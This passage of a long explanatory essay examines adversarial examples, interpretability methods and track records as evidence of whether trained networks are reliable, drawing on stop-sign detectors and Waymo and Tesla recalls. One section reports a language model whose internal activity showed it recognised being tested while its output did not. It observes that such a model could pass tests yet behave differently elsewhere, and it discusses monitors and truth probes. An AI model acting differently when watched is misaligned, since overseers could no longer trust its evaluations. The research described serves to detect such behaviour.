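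Gorton and Lewis propose that superposition could explain why these changes mislead a classifier. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by having features share units, so each feature slightly activates others that overlap with it. This interference is small in an ordinary picture, but a change designed to exploit it can slightly activate many overlapping features, and the effects add up much as the pixel changes did.

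They tested this in toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more overlap between features were generally easier to mislead, and training them on misleading inputs reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, they could test only whether this training reduced overlap, which they had to measure indirectly. If they are right, a network could contain a good stop sign feature that interference sometimes masks.

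Masking cannot explain everything, because changes can also make the light blink when there is no stop sign, whereas packing material never makes an unstruck glass break. If we said that these changes mask a disposition to stay dark, we could excuse any failure of any detector in the same way. Even a detector with random weights could be said to have a disposition to respond to stop signs that every input masks. To avoid this, we need independent evidence that the network has a stop sign feature that the change interferes with, and we can probably get it only by inspecting the network itself.

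### Patterns that people cannot see

The remaining possibility is that the network uses patterns that really do go with stop signs but that people don't notice. A misleading change would then remove the pattern for "stop sign" and add one for something else, while leaving everything that people look at alone. Grote and colleagues call this the predominant interpretation. The main evidence comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, whose central experiment had four steps:

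1. They trained a network in the usual way on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, they picked a new class and altered the picture very slightly so that the network gave that class as its answer. A dog might now get the answer "cat", though it still looked like a dog.
3. They relabelled the picture to match, so that the picture of the dog now had the label "cat". To a person, the resulting collection looks as if someone has labelled it wrongly throughout.
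4. They trained a new network from scratch on this collection alone, and tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

One version of the experiment used a randomly chosen new class for each image. In the other, the original class determined the new one, so that every dog image was relabeled "cat", for example. The experiment was also repeated on part of ImageNet.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
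|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would score 10%. The second version is more striking, despite its lower scores, because a network that learned the visible appearance of dogs from those pictures would call every real dog a cat and score close to zero. The new network must have learned to recognise cats from the faint changes, which can only have helped with ordinary photographs if similar patterns occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

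This result counts against Cappelen and Dever's claim that S and stop signs match in the piles only by coincidence. A coincidental match should not persist in new photographs. The patterns in this experiment carried over from one network to another and then helped to sort photographs that neither had trained on. Their connection with the categories was therefore not an accident of the training pictures, even if the patterns are invisible to us.

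The experiment doesn't rule out patterns that come from how someone gathered or processed the pictures, though. The test photographs came from the same collections as the training pictures, so those patterns would have passed too. If the archive clerk's scanner left an invisibly faint mark on every stop sign picture, the mark would be more than a coincidence in the training data, since it would also identify stop signs in the test photographs, but it would be useless to a driver.

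Ilyas and colleagues report that a little of the accuracy in the random version may come from visible features that leaked into the changes, although this can't explain the other version. They also accept that some adversarial examples don't use hidden patterns, because Preetum Nakkiran made some from which a new network could learn nothing useful. Gorton and Lewis think that interference can explain the relabelling result too, since the changes would contain traces of many useful features that happen to overlap. They haven't tested this directly, but if they are right, the experiment isn't clear evidence for hidden patterns over masking.

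### Lens flares and other artefacts

A pattern can be useful without being a feature of the things in the picture. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that researchers have been too quick to divide what networks detect into signal and noise. He proposes a third category, the artefact, which is a product of the way a system handles its input. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, is not present in the scene, and its shape depends partly on the lens. But people who understand flares can use one to work out where the light is coming from and how strong it is, without mistaking the flare for a real object.

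Buckner takes one of his examples from his own life. When he lived in Germany, cycling through a particular forest on sunny days reliably gave him a visual migraine, probably because of light flickering through the trees. While he lived there, the jagged shapes he saw were a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but nobody would call them a feature of the forest.

A pattern can be real even if people can't see it. Many birds have a type of colour receptor that we lack, so plumage that looks dull to us may have striking markings for them. Buckner connects this with Goodman's riddle about why we should generalise using "green" rather than "grue". One traditional answer is that evolution gave us a sense of similarity that picks out useful properties. But a network might still find other useful properties that we have no sense for.

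Buckner suggests three ways to tell artefacts from real features. Researchers can find out which design choices produce which patterns, check whether very different methods find the same pattern, and see whether acting on the pattern changes anything else in the world. The second check has since produced mixed results. Misleading changes often work on networks with different designs, which suggests that the networks share some patterns. But Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the patterns were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of pictures. They call these patterns "paradigm-wise shortcuts" because their usefulness seems to depend on the type of training.

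An artefact might be good enough for Alfred. If a certain camera always produces a faint halo around red octagons, a detector could rely on the halo as long as every car has that camera. Someone who understood the halo's source would know to retest the detector before the manufacturer changed the lens, which is why Buckner wants a theory of artefacts rather than a ban on them.

### Whether people are swayed too

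If misleading changes also affect people, a network's vulnerability to them can't show that it fails to respond to stop signs, unless people fail to as well. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that subtle changes made to mislead networks also influence people's judgments. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people could often predict which label a machine would give to an image designed to fool it, even when the image looked like television static.

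People may be able to guess a machine's answer without seeing what the machine detects. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people agreed only weakly with networks, and that this agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Agreement dropped to near chance with better controls, including on the answer options.

The evidence is stronger for networks with robust training, meaning training on altered pictures with their correct labels. Several studies have found that changes which mislead these networks also sway people. But *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resemblance is incomplete. The researchers generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two robust classifiers disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers.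 Each of the four classifiers used to make the images agreed with people about half the time. Their average had to be 50%, because each person's choice matched exactly one classifier in the pair, but some could have agreed with people more often than others, and none clearly did. A better comparison comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

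### What robust training has achieved

Robust training reduces errors on misleadingly altered pictures but does not eliminate them. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error rate on altered pictures of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. It has been less successful with photographs. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the robust classifiers averaged about 73% accuracy on unaltered photographs, 8.5 percentage points lower than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Their accuracy fell to 47% on photographs with small misleading changes. The most robust classifier for CIFAR-10 scored 93.6% on unaltered pictures and 75.3% on altered ones, while the best ordinary classifier scored 99.5% on unaltered pictures.

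Larger models and more data also help, but slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 models on several kinds of altered images and found that ten times as much training data reduced how often the changes fooled them by an average of 3.2%. Making the model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%, but a gap between people and machines remained.

If networks use hidden patterns that are helpful but fragile, we would expect robust training to reduce ordinary accuracy, because it discourages the use of those patterns. Ilyas and colleagues found further support for this explanation by making a set of training pictures that contained mainly the features a robust network uses. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust network. But the loss of accuracy would also make sense if robust training reduces the overlap between features, because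 a network with less overlap has room for fewer of them. The loss is therefore consistent with both hidden patterns and masking.

### What a failure found by search says about ordinary driving

A search can find a misleading change for every photograph in a test set even if the network classifies nearly all of the unaltered photographs correctly. The two results are compatible because they concern different images. In the linear example, the designed change moved the result by 4.7 and a random change of the same size moved it by about 0.014, so camera noise would practically never have the same effect. Searches can show that a weakness exists, but their success rate is almost no help in estimating how often a driver will encounter one.

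How much the weakness matters depends on who might exploit it. Grote and colleagues treat robustness as relative to the changes we can reasonably expect in a given setting. Suppose a detector misses 2% of ordinary stop signs, and vandals put effective stickers on one sign in 10,000. The share of missed signs rises from 2% to about 2.01%, which no ordinary test would reveal. But a vandal may choose the sign at the most dangerous junction, and that case matters more to a builder worried about sabotage than the average miss rate does.

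Searches for misleading changes can also point to ordinary failures worth testing for. If the detector relies on faint patterns, a new camera, a different file format or a dirty lens might disturb them even when nobody is trying to mislead it. The builders can test this by processing the same photographs in several ways and comparing the detector's results.

The sticker study leaves a similar question open because it compared altered signs with clean ones, not with signs that had ordinary graffiti on them. A developer could test this by putting the same amount of black and white tape at random on a few hundred stop signs. If the detector still recognizes nearly all of them, the study's search had found an unusual weakness that random markings rarely expose. If the detector often misses them, it will also have trouble with ordinary graffiti.

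## Evidence from inside the network

Cappelen and Dever suppose that S may be a property that no human mind could grasp or express. If so, nobody could find out what a detector responds to by examining its internals, and its builders would have only its behaviour as evidence. But a neural network is much easier to examine than a brain. Anyone with the file can read every weight, record each unit's output for a given photograph, and change any of these numbers to see what happens.

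The network's design and weights describe S completely, so in one sense S is always expressible. But nobody could tell from reading millions of weights whether a sun-bleached stop sign would make the light blink. The question is whether a much shorter description, such as "a red octagon with white marks in the middle", predicts the blinks nearly as well.

### What excites a unit

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that excite the unit most. Researchers can also make a picture for the purpose. They start from random noise and repeatedly adjust every pixel so that the unit's output rises:

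new pixel = old pixel + η × (rate of change of the unit's output with that pixel)

This resembles the training step, except that the pixels change and the weights stay fixed.

If the hundred photographs that most activate a unit all show stop signs at junctions, the photographs alone can't establish whether the unit is responding to the signs or the junctions. An artificial picture is better evidence of what causes the unit to respond, because the procedure that generated it added everything in it to raise the unit's output.

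Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, used both methods on InceptionV1, an image classifier, to study units that seemed to detect curves. They also drew artificial curves on various backgrounds, and found that the units did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated a photograph that excited one unit, its response gradually faded and the unit for the next angle began to respond. Finally, they built curve detectors by setting weights by hand, and these behaved much like the trained ones. They accept that the units may have other, rarer triggers. Still, this is better evidence than a high score on a labelled test, because the handmade detectors show that the mechanism they describe is enough to produce most of the behaviour.

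Some units respond to things nobody had thought to look for. One family in InceptionV1 responds to fine detail on one side and very little on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. These units puzzled the researchers at first but turned out to be simple. We may therefore be able to understand an S even if we have no word for it.

### A car detector made from wheels and windows

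One unit in a fairly late layer of InceptionV1 responds to cars. Its inputs come from units in the previous layer, some of which respond to windows and others to wheels. It has a separate weight for each input at each position in a small grid, so the weights show where each part counts as evidence of a car. Olah and colleagues found that windows count at the top and wheels at the bottom.

Suppose, using invented weights, that windows add 2 to the unit's total in the upper half of the grid and subtract 1 in the lower half, while wheels subtract 1 in the upper half and add 2 in the lower half. The unit is active if the total is above 3.

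| Picture | Windows | Wheels | Total | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 2 | 2 | 4 | active |
| House windows, no wheels | 2 | 0 | 2 | quiet |
| Overturned car | −1 | −1 | −2 | quiet |
| Bicycles parked under house windows | 2 | 2 | 4 | active |

The weights alone are enough to predict that the unit will miss overturned cars and respond to bicycles under windows, even if no photograph in the training or test data shows either. This prediction applies only to this unit, because the network's final answer also depends on many other units, some of which may recognise an overturned car.

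Olah and colleagues say that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that merely correlates with the object. The difference can be seen in the weights. A unit that added up evidence of shiny metal from anywhere in the grid would give an ordinary car and an overturned one the same total.

In this case S is roughly "windows above wheels", which is easy to understand. But in the next layer, Olah and colleagues found the car signal spread over several units that mainly responded to dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, in which features share units. Another unit responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If most units were like that, S would usually be a mix of unrelated things, and Cappelen and Dever's supposition would be much more plausible.

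Nick Cammarata, who found the car circuit with Olah in 2019, now thinks that they misread it. According to Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, no later unit reads the combination of dog units to recover the car. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the units in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the new version 99–100% were. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model, about 90% of the units had one main job, 7% had two related jobs and 2–4% were not yet understood. (The audit counted a unit's positive and negative outputs separately.)

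Cammarata thinks many units that seem to have unrelated jobs started with one job and expanded from it. For example, a unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how weak a response we count and what we consider one job. The Information, a technology news site, calls the research controversial in the headline *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) admires the work but points out that outsiders can't check whether it applies to the leading companies' unpublished designs. If Cammarata is right, superposition is also less likely to be the cause of adversarial examples in real networks, which is the explanation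 Gorton and Lewis proposed.

Even if we could label every unit, we might not have a short description of S. Suppose the light depends on a weighted sum of 1,000 labelled units. If ten of them account for nearly all the difference between blinking and staying dark, we can describe S in a sentence. If all 1,000 contribute about equally, we understand each unit but still have to run the network to find out what it will do.

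How much of S we can express also depends on what we know about the subject. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) examines a network that processes DNA sequences. Its method selected 112 of the network's 352 units and compared the pattern each responded to with a database of short DNA patterns that known proteins bind to. Several first-layer units matched proteins with known roles in the corresponding cell types, although the training included no information about these patterns. Without the database, the patterns would have been strings of letters with no obvious meaning.

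### Probes bring back the two piles

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a category from a network's internal activity. Suppose the builders want to know whether a middle layer of their network carries information about stop signs. They keep the network's weights fixed, run the labelled photographs through it and record the layer's outputs. Then they train the probe, often just a weighted sum with a threshold, to predict each photograph's label from those outputs. If the probe correctly labels 99% of held-out photographs, the layer carries information that predicts the label, but it may not represent stop signs.

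But the builders trained the probe on the same two piles. If every stop sign in the collection stands at a junction, a probe that responds to the shape of the junction will do just as well as one that responds to stop signs. In the archive, a probe that responds to the clerk's white dots will too. We now have the same question about the probe that we had about the network, whether it detects stop signs or only matches them on its training data. Training another probe to check the first would only raise the question again.

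The size of modern networks makes this worse. A weighted sum of 4,096 numbers can separate 4,097 photographs into *any* two piles, even piles that someone made by tossing a coin, unless the numbers happen to line up in a special way. Held-out photographs will expose a probe that has merely fitted a coin, but not one that reads junctions. Landau and Keren connect the difficulty with an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The internal activity that goes with dogs also goes with the light that dogs reflect, and with the occasional horse in bad light, and correlation can't tell us which of these the activity represents. (Whether the horse counts as a mistake depends on what fixes the content of the activity.)

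A probe also can't show that the network uses the information. If a toy network gives red patches a weight of 0 and octagons a weight of 5, a probe on its two inputs can read "red" perfectly, even though red never affects the light.

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann demonstrated this problem in language models in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Other researchers had trained probes to read from a model's internal activity whether it took a statement to be true, using true and false statements on subjects such as cities and companies. Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on statements with "not" added, which reverses their truth. Probes that had done well on the original statements failed on these, because they had learned something that went with truth in the training statements but not in the negated ones.

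Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found a likely reason in *Truth is Universal* (2024). In the models they studied, true and false statements differed along two directions in the internal activity. One difference was the same with or without a "not", and the other reversed. With simplified numbers:

| Statement | True? | Stable signal | Reversing signal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
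| Paris is in Japan | no | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | no | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on statements like the first two can use either signal or both, just as the toy networks could use red patches or octagons. If it uses the sum, it can't tell the last two statements apart, and if it relies mainly on the reversing signal, it gets both wrong. Training on negated statements as well removes this ambiguity, just as photographs of stop signs away from junctions would for the detector, but it doesn't remove ambiguities that nobody has thought of.

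Later results are more encouraging. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao et al., 2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements can also work on negations, other logical combinations and answers to questions. But some models had no consistent truth signal, and the signal was clearer in more capable models. These results show which correlations persist in which settings, so a builder with a new kind of statement, or a new town, would still have to test the probe there.

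### Changing the activity and watching the output

To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers change the network's internal activity and see what happens to the output. They can set a unit to zero, or replace its value with the one it had for a different photograph. Suppose the light goes dark whenever the builders zero a unit thought to detect stop signs, and comes on when they copy that unit's value from a stop sign picture into the network as it processes a picture of an empty street. Then the unit is at least part of what causes the light to blink.

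Examining a network's internal features can settle an ambiguity that the training data leave open. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), Marks, Rager and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender distinguished the two groups just as well as profession did, and the classifier relied heavily on gender. The team broke the network's internal activity down into features, judged which of the influential ones related to gender, and turned those off. The classifier then did much better on biographies of female professors and male nurses, even though the team had given it no new examples. The network represented both gender and profession, so someone who knew which one the task was about could choose between them.

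Such experiments need controls, because damaging almost any part of a network changes its output somewhat. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) turned off selected attention heads in a language model during a copying task. Attention heads pass information between words. The average effect was 0.412 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.029 for heads chosen at random. None of 1,000 random selections did as much damage, so the selected heads clearly matter for copying.

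The selected heads may also matter for everything else the network does. To check, the researchers measured how much more the same change affected copying than arithmetic. The difference was 0.139 for the selected heads, within the range that covered most random selections (−0.130 to 0.163). The paper therefore calls the evidence that the heads are specific to copying suggestive rather than conclusive.

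An intervention can also make a unit's role look smaller than it is. In *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026), some units in the last layer of two language models pushed the output one way while others in the same layer pushed it the other way. Treating the layer as a single unit hid much of this opposition. The cancellation was stronger for the selected units than for random groups matched to them in strength to within 1%. Even if turning off a whole layer barely affects the light, the layer may contain a strong stop sign signal that something else cancels.

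*DiRGeo* (Ahtesham and Zhong, November 2026) shows how easily an effect without a control can mislead. Ahtesham and Zhong made sequences of ten pictures in which an object, such as a bus, gradually enters a scene. They recorded how the internal activity of image networks changed as the object appeared, then trained a small additional network to tell that change from its reverse. It was right 64–93% of the time for real objects and 68–100% of the time for matched controls, such as a blob entering instead of a bus.

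When Ahtesham and Zhong looked for effects of an object's category, 16 of 20 matched control combinations also met the criterion. Someone who had tested only the real objects could have concluded that the networks were responding to what the objects were. They conclude that a strong effect does not by itself show that the effect depends on meaningful content. A builder who finds a unit that responds to stop signs should also test it on plain red discs, blank octagons and other signs of the same size before calling it a stop-sign detector.

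### From complete descriptions to monitors

Some of the largest research teams no longer have describing entire networks as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

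This is partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Their written reasoning, which Lopez-Paz hoped would reveal shortcuts, is therefore a less complete record of how they reached their answers.

One promising approach translates a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together, one to describe the activity in words and the other to rebuild the activity from that description alone. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested but its output didn't say so. Behavioural tests are poorly suited to finding such cases, because a model that recognises tests could pass all of them and behave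 differently elsewhere.

The training rewards accurate rebuilding of the activity but does not explicitly reward true descriptions. If a similar method were applied to the stop sign detector, and stop signs always stood at junctions in its pictures, the description "a junction" might be enough to rebuild the activity that a stop sign had caused. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools in production, but says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

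The teams' change of direction gives Cappelen and Dever some support, since no one can yet give a complete and readable description of a large network. But a builder who wants to rule out white dots only needs to find out how the dots affect the output.

### What the weights leave out

Examining the inside of a network can reveal a problem that no held-out test would. If a builder traces the archive network's blink to a unit that responds to small white dots, they learn that the network will fail on the road, and they can confirm this by erasing a few dots.

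Inspection can also help distinguish two ways that stickers could make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, since both produce the same wrong label. If a well-tested stop sign unit stays active when the stickers are on, and later layers override it, the stickers are masking a response that is still there. If the unit stops responding, the stickers have prevented the detection itself.

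Even if this evidence establishes beyond doubt that the detector responds to red octagons, the builders can't predict how often it will be right in a new town without also knowing how many of the town's stop signs are faded or behind trees, and how many of its shops have octagonal logos. Every unit inspection, probe and intervention would give the same result on the Ohio and Japan copies of the octagon network, although only the Ohio copy finds the local stop signs.

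## The record of detectors in use

A builder who doesn't know how many signs in a new town are faded or hidden can install the detector there and count its mistakes. Alfred would probably value this evidence most. If the detector's light has blinked at every stop sign on its routes for three years, he may see little point in asking about weights, causes or property S.

### What a track record leaves open

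Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a track record alone can't justify the belief that a deep learning model is reliable, but accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on such models.

The general record of deep learning doesn't help, since nobody knows how many attempts to train a model have failed, and those failures wouldn't count against a particular model that works. That model's own record is better evidence, but Duede thinks rare cases weaken it. In many fields, there are so many kinds of unusual event that one or another turns up quite often. Suppose there are 10,000 odd kinds of stop sign scene, such as a sign on the back of a lorry, and each makes up one encounter in a million. Together they account for 1% of encounters, but after 100,000 encounters the detector's record will include fewer than 1,000 of the 10,000 kinds.

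This is only a small problem for estimating the overall error rate. If the detector failed in every odd scene, about 1% of its encounters would go wrong, which would be easy to see in a record of 100,000. But the record can't show *which* of the 9,000 or so untested kinds the detector would get wrong, and this matters if a few of them are especially dangerous.

Duede also relies on the finding that equally accurate networks can behave very differently in new conditions. A record therefore applies only to one set of weights, and a manufacturer that retrains its detector can't simply transfer the old record to the new version. Finally, engineers don't understand the network's workings well enough to work out the conditions under which it would fail. Inspection can sometimes identify such conditions, as it did for the unit that responds to windows above wheels, but Duede is right that it seldom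 does so for a whole network.

### Thermometers, telescopes and mathematicians

People also trust instruments they don't understand. Seventeenth-century astronomers could not explain how their lenses magnified, yet Galileo kept improving his telescopes. Duede attributes this trust to the regular physical processes that such instruments exploit. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron loose from a gas, an electric field drives that electron into others, and the resulting cascade produces a measurable charge. Once tests have established the conditions in which this process works, users can rely on it without understanding it.

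Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure that people designed. Nobody checks every step when a computer approximates the motion of a double pendulum, but scientists can justify both the equations and the method of approximation. Duede thinks a trained network fits neither description. It is a mathematical function, so no physical process connects its answer directly to the world. And although we know the arithmetic, we don't know what principles it implements or when they apply.

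The first half of this argument is less convincing for a detector in a car, where light from the sign starts a causal chain that ends in the blink. The weights are also at least as constant as the properties of mercury. A better reason to trust the thermometer more is that each test of it supports conclusions about more untested cases. If a thermometer is right at 10 and 30 degrees, it will be nearly right at 20, because mercury expands smoothly. In the experiments with computer models of vehicles, by contrast, turning an object by about ten degrees sometimes changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

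Duede also compares networks with experts. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician has proved it and others have reviewed the proof. The physicist can't follow the proof, but Duede thinks the trust is justified only because somebody can. Even if a network has reasons for its answers, nobody can examine them in the same way. The contrast is weaker for radiologists, for example, who may recognise a tumour without being able to say exactly how. Their colleagues may have to rely partly on how often later tests have proved them right.

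Duede concludes that trust in deep learning needs a new kind of justification and suggests that experiments on the models may provide it.

### Signs of reliability outside the network

Computational reliabilism offers a justification that doesn't require anyone to understand the network. Durán and Formanek proposed it in 2018 for computer simulations. Grote and colleagues list its four indicators of reliability: formal checks and tests of the program, stable performance in varied settings, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and the judgment of experts. A track record is only one of these, and the others may fill some of the gaps that Duede identifies.

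Durán, in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, extends the view to machine learning and gives an example in which accuracy is plainly not enough. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. Durán reports that it was right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was genuine. This check would not expose a shortcut, since the archive network would also fall to chance if retrained on shuffled labels. Durán objects that the classifier was not connected to any accepted theory of crime, and that what counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions.

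His favourable example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid. Scientists could compare the suggestion with what they already knew about how the virus enters cells. Others then raised concerns about harm to some patients, and the debate and laboratory work that followed helped to determine how far to accept the result. For a stop sign detector, the background knowledge would include the regulations that fix the shape and colour of the signs.

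Grote and colleagues object that the last two of the four indicators presuppose settled standards for using a model and for judging when to trust it. But machine learning tends to unsettle those standards in the fields that adopt it. Judges, for example, disagree about how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate of risk. Computational reliabilism may therefore presuppose the understanding of these models that it was meant to provide.

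The objection is strongest where a field has little experience of such systems. An indicator, such as expert approval or a successful test, is useful only if it tends to go with reliability, and our evidence for that comes from past systems. We still have to ask whether it will go with reliability in the next system, much as we ask whether S will go with stop signs in new photographs. Durán accepts that no indicator is certain or permanent. But we can investigate the question by finding out how often systems that passed their checks later failed.

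### Cars that stopped and then drove on

American school buses have a stop sign on an arm that swings out while children get on or off, and drivers generally have to wait until it folds back. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the Atlanta incident that prompted the investigation. The car stopped for the bus, then drove around its front and past the extended stop arm, close to children getting off.

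Waymo explained the cause that December in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. In some cars that had stopped for a school bus, the software then determined that the car was blocking the bus and should move on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

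These cars had responded to the bus before making a bad decision about what to do next. Counting each illegal pass as a detection failure would underestimate how well the system recognises buses and their signs. A recall from May 2026 is similar. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop after *detecting* a flooded lane on a fast road.

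The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. The car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

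Fixing such behaviour has proved difficult. Waymo installed new software in November 2025 after validation that it described as successful. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a year later NHTSA began to review whether the fix had worked on 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it was complete. According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026), Waymo replied that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026.

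### Cars that missed the sign

Waymo reported clearer failures of detection in June 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix that April in which cars did not recognise signs closing a motorway ramp and drove past them into construction zones. In May, seven cars entered lanes with active construction near San Francisco. Waymo said this happened because the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both.

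The two kinds of failure are harder to separate in the complaints about Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, which requires an attentive driver. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened an investigation into about 2.9 million vehicles based on 58 incidents. Eighteen complaints and one media report alleged that cars had failed to stop fully or stay stopped at red lights, or had not correctly detected and displayed the light's state. In a separate investigation, NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system had not detected glare and other conditions that impaired its cameras, or had not warned the driver, until just before impact.

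A regulator needs internal records to tell these failures apart. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter whose scope includes Tesla's stop sign feature, NHTSA asks for a timeline of each crash. Tesla must state how the system classified the relevant signs and signals, whether those classifications were correct, and whether the system's perception conflicted with map data. NHTSA asks separately what the system planned to do.

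The question about maps also applies to successes. If a car's map marks every stop sign in town, the car could stop at all of them even if its camera network detected none. Its perfect record would then depend on whoever made the map, much as the archive network's record depended on the clerk. To learn whether the network detects the signs, the builders would have to compare its output with the map, or test the car at a sign the map leaves out.

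### A hundred million miles

The record also includes a substantial success, Waymo's driving system, which passed 100 million miles in July 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its vehicles have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. That comparison depends on how well Waymo matched the human drivers' roads and conditions to its own. Still, so large a difference over so many miles would be hard to explain by luck. Alfred could reasonably cite it as evidence that a system built on trained networks can work well for years outside the laboratory.

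The injury rate reflects how whole cars perform, though, and a car can avoid a pedestrian in several ways. Its sensors may pick up an obstacle without classifying it, and driving slowly leaves more time to brake. We therefore can't infer from the injury rate how often the network correctly labels a person or a sign. The 100 million miles also didn't reveal the school bus problem that Waymo later traced to its August release, because the cars had driven those miles with earlier software.

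### Three million encounters without a failure

Suppose a builder wants to show that a detector misses fewer than one stop sign in a million. The calculation for a perfect held-out test also applies to encounters on the road. For 95% confidence, we set (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 5%, with the failure rate *p* at one in a million, and solve for the number of encounters *n*:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 2,996,000

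So the builder needs about three million encounters without a single failure. If there is one failure, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million.

A fleet of 3,000 cars that each pass 20 ordinary stop signs a day would reach this total in 50 days. If each car meets only one stopped school bus a week, the same total would take 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, and school holidays would make it longer. A new software version every few months would restart the count long before then, unless the builder had good reason to think the changes didn't affect how the cars respond to buses.

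The encounters also have to be independent, and they rarely are. Five of Waymo's six events in Phoenix happened on a single day, and so did the seven near San Francisco, on a single day of their own. Several of the Tesla incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there. That fix could improve the record without improving the system at other intersections.

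Suppose the 3,000 cars all drive in one town with 5,000 stop signs. In 50 days they pass each sign 600 times on average. If the detector either always recognises a given sign or always misses it, the repeated passes add nothing, and the builder has 5,000 independent results rather than three million. Even if those signs are a random sample of the signs elsewhere, a perfect record shows only that the detector misses fewer than about 0.06% of them, which is 600 times the limit that three million independent results would give. The record is still excellent evidence that the detector will recognise the same 5,000 signs, as long as neither the signs nor the software changes.

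### A hospital that did not supply the data

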